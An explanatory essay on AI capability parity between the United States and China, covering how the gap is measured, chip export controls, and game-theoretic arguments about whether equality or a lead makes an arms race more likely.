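# Capability parity as a target for AI governance, and how it affects arms races

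## What capability parity means and how large the gap is now

Capability parity is a state in which two or more rivals have artificial intelligence (AI) systems of roughly equal ability. A government or AI company may also adopt parity as a goal, aiming to be neither far behind nor far ahead of its strongest competitor. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, though the same question arises between companies in one country, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people think the leader should keep its lead for as long as it can. Others think rough equality is safer, and a third group would limit how capable the systems become, and how fast, regardless of the gap between rivals. Much of the disagreement is about how each aim would affect the competition, and whether it would contribute to an arms race.

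### The vocabulary

Frontier capability is what the most capable AI systems at a given time can do. In 2026, for instance, it included completing an attack on a simulated company network, from first entry to final objective, without human help. Two rivals are at parity when their frontier capabilities are roughly equal, whether advanced or primitive.

The capability gap is the difference in measured capability between leader and follower at one moment. If the leader's best model solves 80% of a set of tasks and the follower's best solves 70%, the gap on those tasks is ten percentage points. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. If the leader's models first solved 70% in March and the follower's first did so in September, the lag is six months. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped. A follower with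 few chips might need ten months to get from 70% to 80%, even though its calendar lag is only six, while a follower that can copy a known method might need two. How long the leader could pause without losing its lead depends on catch-up time, but nearly every published figure is a capability gap or a calendar lag.

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up their means of fighting in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Many arms races stem from a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and provoke a response. For example, a state that trains a model to find flaws in its own networks also acquires a tool for attacking its neighbour's, and the neighbour will then want one too. If each build-up causes the next, the result is a spiral. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to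 let its holder impose its will on rivals. A state would have one if it could disable another's nuclear forces before they could be launched.

### Scores, means and the ability to harm

Parity can mean equal scores on public tests, equal resources (computing power, money and skilled staff), or equal ability to harm or deter. A country can have one of these without the others, and in 2026 China's position differed on each.

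In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a platform where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same request. On public scores, this looked much like parity. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then reported on the model's usefulness for hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was to take over a simulated corporate network, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Another test had 41 tasks that required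 turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

Those tests were preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability rests on a single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Still, the gap is too large to be noise. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest American models managed six or seven. A model that succeeds even once in ten tries can already do real damage to a small, badly defended organisation. Deterrence likewise depends on whether a side can do enough harm, and a follower may reach that point while still well behind the leader.

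The gap in resources is wider still. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Stanford University figures reported by Business Today put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese sum. Business Today warns that this likely understates Chinese spending, because much of it passes through state-backed funds. American developers built 50 major models that year and Chinese developers built 30. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power is of little use without advanced chips and memory. Qian adds that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. China's models are therefore much closer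 to the American frontier than its resources would suggest. This is partly due to diffusion, the passage of knowledge or capability from leader to follower by publication, imitation, hiring or theft.

### Routes to parity

Rivals can become equal in three ways. The follower may catch up, through its own research or by copying. The leader may share what it has, for instance by publishing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it. Or both may accept a common limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, and the leader waits at that limit until the follower reaches it.

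The value of parity depends on how rivals reach it. Catching up leaves the frontier moving, and a leader that dislikes being caught can respond by speeding up its own development. Sharing closes the gap at once, but it also hands over the ability to do harm. A common limit sets the level at which the rivals meet, and each only has to know that the other is below it. Without a limit, a state that wants to match its rival has to track how capable the rival is as both advance, which is much harder to measure, as attempts in 2026 show.

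### Estimates of the American lead in 2026

The smallest estimates of the gap are percentage differences between models' scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". Its main evidence is the Arena ranking for March 2026, where the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%. On this measure the gap had widened since February 2025, when it was 5 points, or 0.4%. According to Mint, Bloomberg's research arm found a similar gap in October on LiveBench, another public collection of tests. The best Chinese model trailed by 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's leading model 83.4. Only three of the fifteen models in the ranking were Chinese.

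Estimates in months are less favourable to China. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. This average is historical and doesn't give the gap for any particular month of 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this later Chinese model, released in mid-June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, a lag of about six months. At hacking, it was about as capable as an American model from February, a lag of about four months.

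Opinion in the press swung much more than these measurements did. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when American export controls on chips began in 2022. In June 2026 David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). After the Chinese releases that July, Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", although one analyst he interviewed doubted that anybody truly knew what was going on. Opinion had shifted again by mid-September, when ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 had dropped from third in the world in July to ninth, behind newer American models, on the Intelligence Index of the testing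 firm Artificial Analysis.

The latest figures suggest a wider gap. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the same index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. It also cited an Epoch estimate that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, a model older than Fable 5.2. The article's own figure of up to nine months deserves less weight because it is a projection based on tighter export controls and new defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a more capable one). A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the index. Neither article explains why this gap is smaller than the 18 points between the November scores.

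This evidence suggests that in late 2026 the best public Chinese models were six to eight months behind the best public American ones, and somewhat closer in certain skills. The claim that the gap has closed is based on measures poorly suited to showing whether it has.

### How 3% can be most of a year

A percentage gap in Arena scores is close to meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Arena uses a system like chess ratings, in which only the differences between scores matter. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model that is *d* points ahead wins a share of votes equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a model with a 39-point lead wins about 56 votes in 100. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the leader would win the same share of votes, but the gap would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%.

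Dividing the gap by the speed of progress is more informative. The best American score on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of 98 points in thirteen months, or 7.5 points a month. At that speed, a 39-point gap equals a little over five months of progress. On Epoch's scale, DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, scores 144.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from two weeks earlier, scores 154.0. The difference of 9.4 points is 6%, but according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about eight months of progress.

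The measured gap shrinks further on tests that the best models have nearly solved. CAISI's statistical method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The agency put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should be about fourteen times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that DeepSeek's model solves 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99.7% of the time, so the same difference in ability produces a gap of less than four points.

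CAISI's results follow this pattern. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. On PortBench, a private software test built by CAISI, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a largely private test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 79%. An average weighted toward mathematics will therefore be near parity, even though the gap on harder tasks is large. Faulty questions make top scores cluster even more closely, because no model can reliably score on a question whose answer key is wrong. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%.

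### Tests that developers can see

According to DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro, which used benchmarks the company chose, the model matched American systems that were two months old. CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind. This six-month difference is as large as most estimates of the gap itself, and much of it arises because the two sides used different tests.

Deliberate cheating is one possible cause, but it may not be the main one. Interconnects' newsletter piece *GLM-5.3* reports that many laboratories buy training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they trail. It treats this as ordinary industry practice and suggests that GLM-5.3 is a narrower model than its American rivals. Such training does improve a model at the tested tasks, but it improves the model less at everything else, so public scores overstate its general ability. Small choices by the tester also affect scores.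 In its GLM-5.2 study, CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by the Chinese developer and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On those tests, GLM-5.2 was within about two points of the best American model.

CAISI is an agency of one of the two rivals, so readers in Beijing have reason to be wary of it. But it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its private tests are the evidence least likely to have been contaminated by training, though no outsider can repeat them.

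### Dating a moving target

A lag in months is also hard to measure, because models are released weeks or months apart and a follower's model rarely matches one of the leader's earlier scores exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 sets out the options. Suppose the leader released a model scoring 100 in January and one scoring 120 in July, and the follower released one scoring 110 in October. The lag is nine months measured from the January model, three months from the July model, and six months from a straight line drawn between them. scaling01 prefers the fitted line, which CAISI also uses.

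Even careful methods give different estimates of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that models with published weights, which include most of the leading Chinese models, have trailed the closed frontier in 2026 by an average of 8 points and four months. But at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if the frontier was improving faster than average when the leading models passed those scores. The scores are also uncertain: Epoch's confidence interval for DeepSeek V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a range equal to about five months of progress at the frontier.

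Benchmarks also go out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits only the models of a certain era, so a fixed set misstates how a gap has changed over the years. Early on, the tests are too hard to separate weak models, and later they are too easy to separate strong ones. Replacing the tests solves that problem, but the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Artificial Analysis changed its method in the autumn of 2026, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on some of the added tests, so part of the apparent widening by November comes from the change in method.

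Finally, public scores cover only released models. In June 2026, according to Axios, the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release its two newest models, so anyone comparing released models then was comparing Chinese models with older American ones. The real lag is the public lag plus the time the leader holds its models back before release, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If the public lag is six months, the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the real lag is nine months. Outsiders do not know either waiting time, and the leader's may grow as its models become more dangerous to release.

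### Aiming at something this hard to see

A government that wants to stay within three months of its rival must first choose a measure, and that choice largely determines how close it appears to be. The goal is almost met by LiveBench's figure, but the country has hardly begun by CAISI's. The government must then wait for the rival to release something, and the resulting estimate may have a margin of error several months wide, for models that may already be months old inside the company that made them. Present methods can distinguish a follower half a year behind from one that is level or two years behind, but they cannot reliably distinguish three months from six. A parity target can therefore only be a broad band. A government that treats it as an exact number will spend much of its effort reacting to the timing of releases. Commentators reacted this way when they took Kimi K3's third place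 for the end of the American lead, and the model then fell to ninth without having changed.

Better measurement would help, but it requires private tests that both sides trust, a fixed method, and access to unreleased models. The rivals would have to cooperate on each of these before they had agreed on anything else.

Officials might not act on a good measure of the gap even if they had one. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian says the sense of threat there depends less on benchmarks than on impressions of Chinese strength in talent, data and electricity, which seems right about the politics. Qian also takes Epoch's index to show that China is "nowhere close to catching up". That is a strong description of a lag that has at times been four months, and a reader in Washington could find the same index alarming.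 If each side adopts the reading that worries it more, both can believe they are behind and race to catch up, which is one way for a spiral to start.

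## The case for keeping a lead

Officials in Washington could not tell Qian how large a lead would let them slow down, but Anthropic has specified the lead it wants. Its policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. The best Chinese models were six to eight months behind in late 2026, so the lead would have to grow to between one and a half and four times that size. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants to restrict. But the argument is older than the paper, and people outside the company have made most of it.

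In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had for years followed a "sliding scale" approach that kept it only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this no longer suited the times, and that in fields such as advanced chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) calls the new policy the Sullivan doctrine but describes its goal as staying several generations ahead, which is closer to the policy Sullivan was replacing.

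In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied the argument to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. The Trump administration kept the goal. Its *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world."

### A margin to spend or a position to hold

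Advocates want a lead for two different purposes. One is a safety margin, which gives the leader time to slow down when its systems become dangerous. The other is dominance, which requires the leader to keep its lead and preferably extend it. If the most dangerous stage of development requires six months of extra testing, and the follower would need a year to catch up, the safety margin is already large enough and widening it adds little safety. A leader seeking dominance has no point at which its lead is large enough, and every month of caution reduces that lead.

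Most advocates want a lead for both safety and dominance. Aschenbrenner hopes the leader will give up part of its lead for safety and enforce rules on everyone else. In his 2022 speech, Sullivan set no upper limit on the lead and described export controls as a way to wear down an adversary's military over time. The Action Plan seeks dominance most openly. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* quotes its goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

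Sullivan (2026) is more restrained in *The Tech High Ground*, writing that the point is not simply to beat China, that the contest has no end date, and that cooperation on shared risks must be a core part of the strategy. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line. That may be realistic, but without one the leader has no obvious point at which to start using up its lead.

### Time for safety

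Aschenbrenner expects what he calls an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better successors. He argues that during this period developers may find that they cannot yet trust or control what they have built. They could then wait, perhaps for six months, or move a large share of their computing power from making systems more capable to making them safe. A developer with a two-year lead could do either and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end a six-month delay four months behind, so it would probably not delay.

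This arithmetic assumes that a follower two years behind needs two years to catch up. If it can catch up faster, the leader can wait less than two years before losing its lead. The leader's ability to move computing power to safety work depends less on catch-up speed. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, under tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector. It could then devote half its computing power to safety and still have more than five times China's total for everything else. But several competing companies share the American total, so no single developer has that much to spare.

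Anthropic's version of the argument is that if Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Its evidence is mostly about how Chinese developers behave. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that the more careful side leads, but they don't show that American developers become more careful as their lead grows. The safety-margin argument depends on that link, which researchers study directly using formal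 models of races.

### Keeping a decisive advantage from an authoritarian rival

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner then supposes that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would equal at least 20 or 30 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

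He thinks such a lead could overcome even nuclear weapons. Whoever held the lead could locate submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with swarms of tiny drones, and build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. A dictator with the same technology could make his rule permanent, because robot soldiers and police would not mutiny. Anthropic similarly argues that repression has always depended on people willing to carry it out.

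Anthropic also cites an existing model, its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser, with access to it, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This is the best-supported part of the argument, because the capability already exists.

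The claims about superintelligence are less secure. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four of them: that AI could give a state a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the country could get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that trying is its best option even after rivals react. Someone can accept the first and reject the rest. Mateusz notes that the United States failed to get the political outcomes it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being much stronger than its opponents. The Gulf War shows that a state with a technological lead can destroy an army in the field, but it needs more than that lead to impose its will on the country afterwards.

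Even if all four claims hold, the United States may not need a lead to keep Beijing from gaining a decisive advantage, because parity would also prevent it. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that the country need not be the uncontested leader but must not fall clearly behind.

Advocates of a lead reply that parity is fragile. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones, so a country that fell slightly behind might never catch up. Anthropic adds that China could still come out ahead if it were nearly level in models but faster at putting them to use in its economy and armed forces. Aschenbrenner's argument is strong if progress becomes explosive, but if progress stays gradual, a country that falls a few months behind has time to catch up.

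### Leverage and discouragement

A country that leads in AI can offer other countries things they want, such as chips and access to its models, in return for obeying safety rules. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear energy as a precedent. The United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons, and backed the arrangement with its military power. He thinks a treaty between near equals would fail because each would be too tempted to advance in secret, which is known as breakout.

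Anthropic likewise writes that the prospects for talks with China are best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage", and Sullivan expects greater technological capacity to bring more leverage in negotiations over risk. The Action Plan focuses more on standards and markets. Its introduction predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards (the introduction is reproduced in *Noteworthy*, a 2025 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank). The White House also wants to turn the American lead into a lasting alliance of countries that use American technology.

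The nuclear precedent supports a narrower claim than Aschenbrenner makes: a lead in AI might help the United States set rules for third countries without giving it much influence over China. Between 1945 and 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power, it proposed international control and the Soviet Union refused. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own and supported the treaty, which mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons.

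Some advocates also hope that a wide lead will persuade challengers to stop trying to catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage and share the benefits with countries that join. He writes that adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, quotes this passage to dispute it.

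The argument for keeping a lead is that a challenger weighs the cost of competing against its chance of winning, and a wide and growing lead makes that chance small. According to Anthropic, the lead might grow by itself because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and better models help build their successors. Talent and allies also gather around the leader.

Recent history gives little support to the hope that a lead will discourage China from competing. Chow reported that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in 2022, but Chinese companies kept going and cut it to months. Aschenbrenner also predicted that Beijing would make extraordinary efforts to compete once it saw what AI could do. Anthropic's target of one to two years is smaller than the lead that failed to discourage Chinese companies. It would discourage China only if the lead kept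 growing or Beijing came to believe that it couldn't close the gap.

### How chip controls are meant to hold the gap open

Export controls are the main tool for keeping a lead. AI developers need huge numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. Rules on chips stop companies from selling their most powerful processors to China, and rules on chipmaking equipment deny China the machines it would need to make its own, above all extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. If both work, Chinese laboratories have less computing power for training models, running experiments and serving customers, and they cannot make up the shortage at home.

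The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022 and later extended them. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, responded with the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market that complied with the rules. The Trump administration banned the H20's export in April 2025, and the next month it scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most of the world. David Sacks complained that the rule had restricted the spread of American technology, according to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025). The Action Plan, by contrast, called for closing gaps in the equipment controls. It also proposed using location checks built into chips to detect whether they had ended up in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025).

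The administration then loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case.

The H200 decision shows that the two purposes of a lead can require opposite policies. A government that wants time should withhold its best chips, but one that wants the world to depend on American technology has a reason to sell them, because a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia is not buying from Huawei, China's main chip designer. The Action Plan contains a similar conflict. It encourages American developers to publish model weights so that American models become global standards, but Chinese laboratories can download the weights too.

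Since the H200 decision, Congress has focused on closing off ways around the controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of controlled chips in foreign data centres, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. A House committee also unanimously approved a bill against distillation. That spring, Sullivan called relaxing the controls a voluntary surrender of one of America's most decisive advantages. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the looser controls contradicted Aschenbrenner's forecast that Washington would tighten security as AI advanced.

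### What the controls have achieved

The controls have restricted China's chips much more than its models. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. Other estimates are much higher, at 11 to one (cited by Anthropic) and 16 to one (from 80,000 Hours), so the exact ratio is uncertain. Chinese production will not close the gap soon. Anthropic also cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese laboratories say a shortage of chips is a chief constraint. They have a reason to press for more American chips, but their complaint is consistent with the production figures.

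Yet Chinese models' lag behind American ones shrank from years to months while the controls were in force. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese talent and to leaks. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Trump tightened the controls. The Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the law restricts chip sales but not remote use. Distillation also lets Chinese developers get more out of the chips they have.

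Anthropic believes that without the controls China would have caught up or taken the lead. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, and the shrinking lag is consistent both with controls that slowed China down and with controls that hardly mattered. If computing power compounds as Anthropic describes, the lag should now start to grow. The wider gap that Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 fits this prediction, though a change in the index's method accounts for part of the increase.

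### Objections and replies

A leader may use its lead to go faster. The Action Plan calls for American companies to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", so the US government, though already ahead, treated regulation as a threat to its position. Defenders can point out that the plan also calls for better testing and for research on how to understand and control AI systems. Sullivan argues that safety standards speed up adoption, because companies and officials hold back from systems they don't trust.

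Aschenbrenner makes the more modest argument that a lead gives the leader room to slow down if it needs to. This is right, but it doesn't settle who would slow down. An American company that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, and some companies have made their safety pledges depend on how far ahead they are. A national lead will produce caution only if the government requires it or the leading companies agree to it.

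The follower may also treat the lead as a threat. The Cairo Review argues that American controls have made conflict more likely and blocked progress on global safety rules. By May 2025 China had retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers elsewhere need. Mateusz recalls that the American atomic bomb prompted the Soviet one, and finds that the Chinese leadership has mostly been interested in particular uses of AI. On this view, an American bid for superintelligence could start the race it was meant to win, and might even provoke an attack.

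Advocates reply that China is competing anyway. Anthropic notes that China wants to lead in AI and has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. Sullivan adds that pressure doesn't rule out agreement. In 2024, two years after the controls began, Biden persuaded President Xi Jinping to agree that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is useful evidence, but neither side had to give up a system it wanted to build. China's spending shows that it would compete in AI and chips whatever Washington did, but not that it would race to build superintelligence.

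How threatened Beijing feels will depend partly on what Washington says it wants the lead for. A government that wanted only a safety margin could reduce Beijing's alarm by stating how large a lead it needed and what it would do once it had it. The Action Plan offers no such assurance. Anthropic does give a size, but in its preferred scenario the lead is still growing in 2028.

The third objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a top priority, and spent heavily on them, before anyone in Washington considered the controls. Anthropic points to the Made in China 2025 programme and a national chip investment fund, both older than the controls. It adds that China still lacks EUV machines and struggles to make enough advanced memory.

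This shows that China would have wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may have sped up its effort to make them by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Aschenbrenner doubted in 2024 that chips would hold China back for long. He thought China could make good enough processors with older methods and build power plants much faster than the United States. Huawei's small share of production so far is evidence against his view. For the next two or three years, the controls probably deny China more computing power than they cause it to build. Over ten years, the reverse could be true.

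### What the case assumes

The safety-margin argument depends on developers recognising the dangerous stage in time, knowing how long China would need to catch up, and being able to make the systems safe with months of extra work. If the problem takes ten years to solve, a two-year lead is too short. The argument also depends on the leader keeping its discoveries secret. Aschenbrenner warned that American laboratories were so badly protected that China could steal their methods or model weights, and a lead in chips would then matter much less.

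The argument from decisive advantage assumes that a gap in AI capability turns into military power before the follower can copy the technology or find a defence against it. It also assumes that the winner would use that power well. Mateusz warns that winning could concentrate power in a small group of officials and developers, and so damage the democracy the lead was supposed to protect.

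## The case for parity

Supporters of parity doubt one or both of the assumptions behind the case for a lead, that the right country will win and that it will use its power well. Some argue that a state with a close rival has too much to lose from racing. Others think no state should hold a decisive advantage, however good its intentions. Countries that are behind have another reason to want parity, because they don't want to depend on systems that a rival can withdraw.

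### Why near equals might call off a race

In January 2025 DeepSeek released r1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and many people in Washington concluded that the United States had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that if China had caught up, the United States should race less. They doubted that China had caught up, because OpenAI had already announced a better model.

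One argument for parity likens AI competition between two countries to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may sensibly run if the opponent is still at the starting line, but two runners who start level should cancel the race if they can. Similarly, the closer two countries are in AI capability, the more seriously each must take the possibility of losing.

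Goldstein and Salib give no figures, but their argument can be illustrated with invented ones. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a state, losing 0, and the status quo, in which neither side dominates, 50. Suppose also that the state dislikes risk, so its utility (how much it values an outcome when making choices) is the square root of these numbers. Winning then has a utility of 10, losing 0, and the status quo about 7.1. If the state has a 90% chance of winning, its expected utility from racing is 0.9 × 10 = 9.0, which is more than 7.1, so it races. If it has a 50% chance, its expected utility from racing is 5.0, so it prefers the status quo.

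The break-even point is a 71% chance of winning, above which a rival prefers racing to a truce. Both rivals therefore prefer a truce when each has a 29% to 71% chance of winning, so rough parity is enough. This helps because governments can only measure the gap roughly. But each government acts on its own estimate, so if both believed they had a 75% chance of winning, both would race, even though at least one must be wrong.

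The result also depends on how much a state dislikes risk and how much it values the status quo. A state indifferent to risk would value a 50% chance of winning as much as the status quo, so it would race if it had any advantage. A risk-averse state that expected to decline without a race might value the status quo at only 20, a utility of about 4.5, and would race even at parity. Goldstein and Salib think cooperation is worth more than the status quo because both countries would still get the economic growth and medical advances that AI could bring. If those benefits raised the value of cooperation to 70, a state would need an 84% chance of winning before it preferred to race.

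So far the example assumes that a state can choose the status quo, but it can do so only if its rival also holds back. Suppose two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race, and a state racing alone has a 90% chance. The table gives the expected utility for one of them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| **State races** | 9.0 | 5.0 |

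If the rival races, the incentive to race returns, because the state gets 5.0 by racing and 1.0 by holding back. With these numbers, the state also does better by racing if the rival holds back. The rival faces the same choice, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get 5.0 each, though each would get 7.1 if both held back.

The outcome changes if cheating brings only a small advantage. If each side would notice the other's secret project within weeks and respond, a head start might raise the cheater's chance of winning to only 60%. Racing first would then give a payoff of 6.0, and each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. On Goldstein and Salib's argument, near equals therefore have good reason to want a truce, but whether they can keep one depends on verification.

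Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that an AI race has no end point and that each further advance may be worth more than the last. A system 5% better than the rival's might capture an extra 5% of world output, and one 10% better might capture an extra 20%. They reply that the country already ahead in such a race has the most reason to keep racing, whereas two equals would gain little from a small advance and each could cancel the other's advance by matching it. This reply is weak because a far-sighted state will value a small early lead for the larger gains it makes possible, and because two countries that keep matching each other's advances are already in an arms race.

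### Why no state should win

The balance-of-power argument applies whatever each side's chance of winning. If only one state had superintelligence, all the others would have to rely on its goodwill. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states will not accept this. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. The argument applies even if the leading state means well, because its rivals cannot be sure of its intentions and its next government may have different ones.

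An AI arms race is dangerous even before one side wins it. As Goldstein and Salib point out, a country that gets a powerful military AI first has an incentive to use it before its rival catches up. A country that expects to fall behind may prefer war now to war later. If both countries get the technology at about the same time, both motives are much weaker. Parity would therefore make the leader less likely to be attacked, which is a strong reason for the leader to accept it.

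Equal capability doesn't always make both sides safe, however. If AI let a state destroy its rival's forces in a single attack, two equally capable states would each have a reason to strike first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr attributes the nuclear peace of the Cold War to each side's guaranteed ability to retaliate after an attack. On this view, parity in AI would keep the peace only if both countries could survive a first strike, whether by cyberattack or missile.

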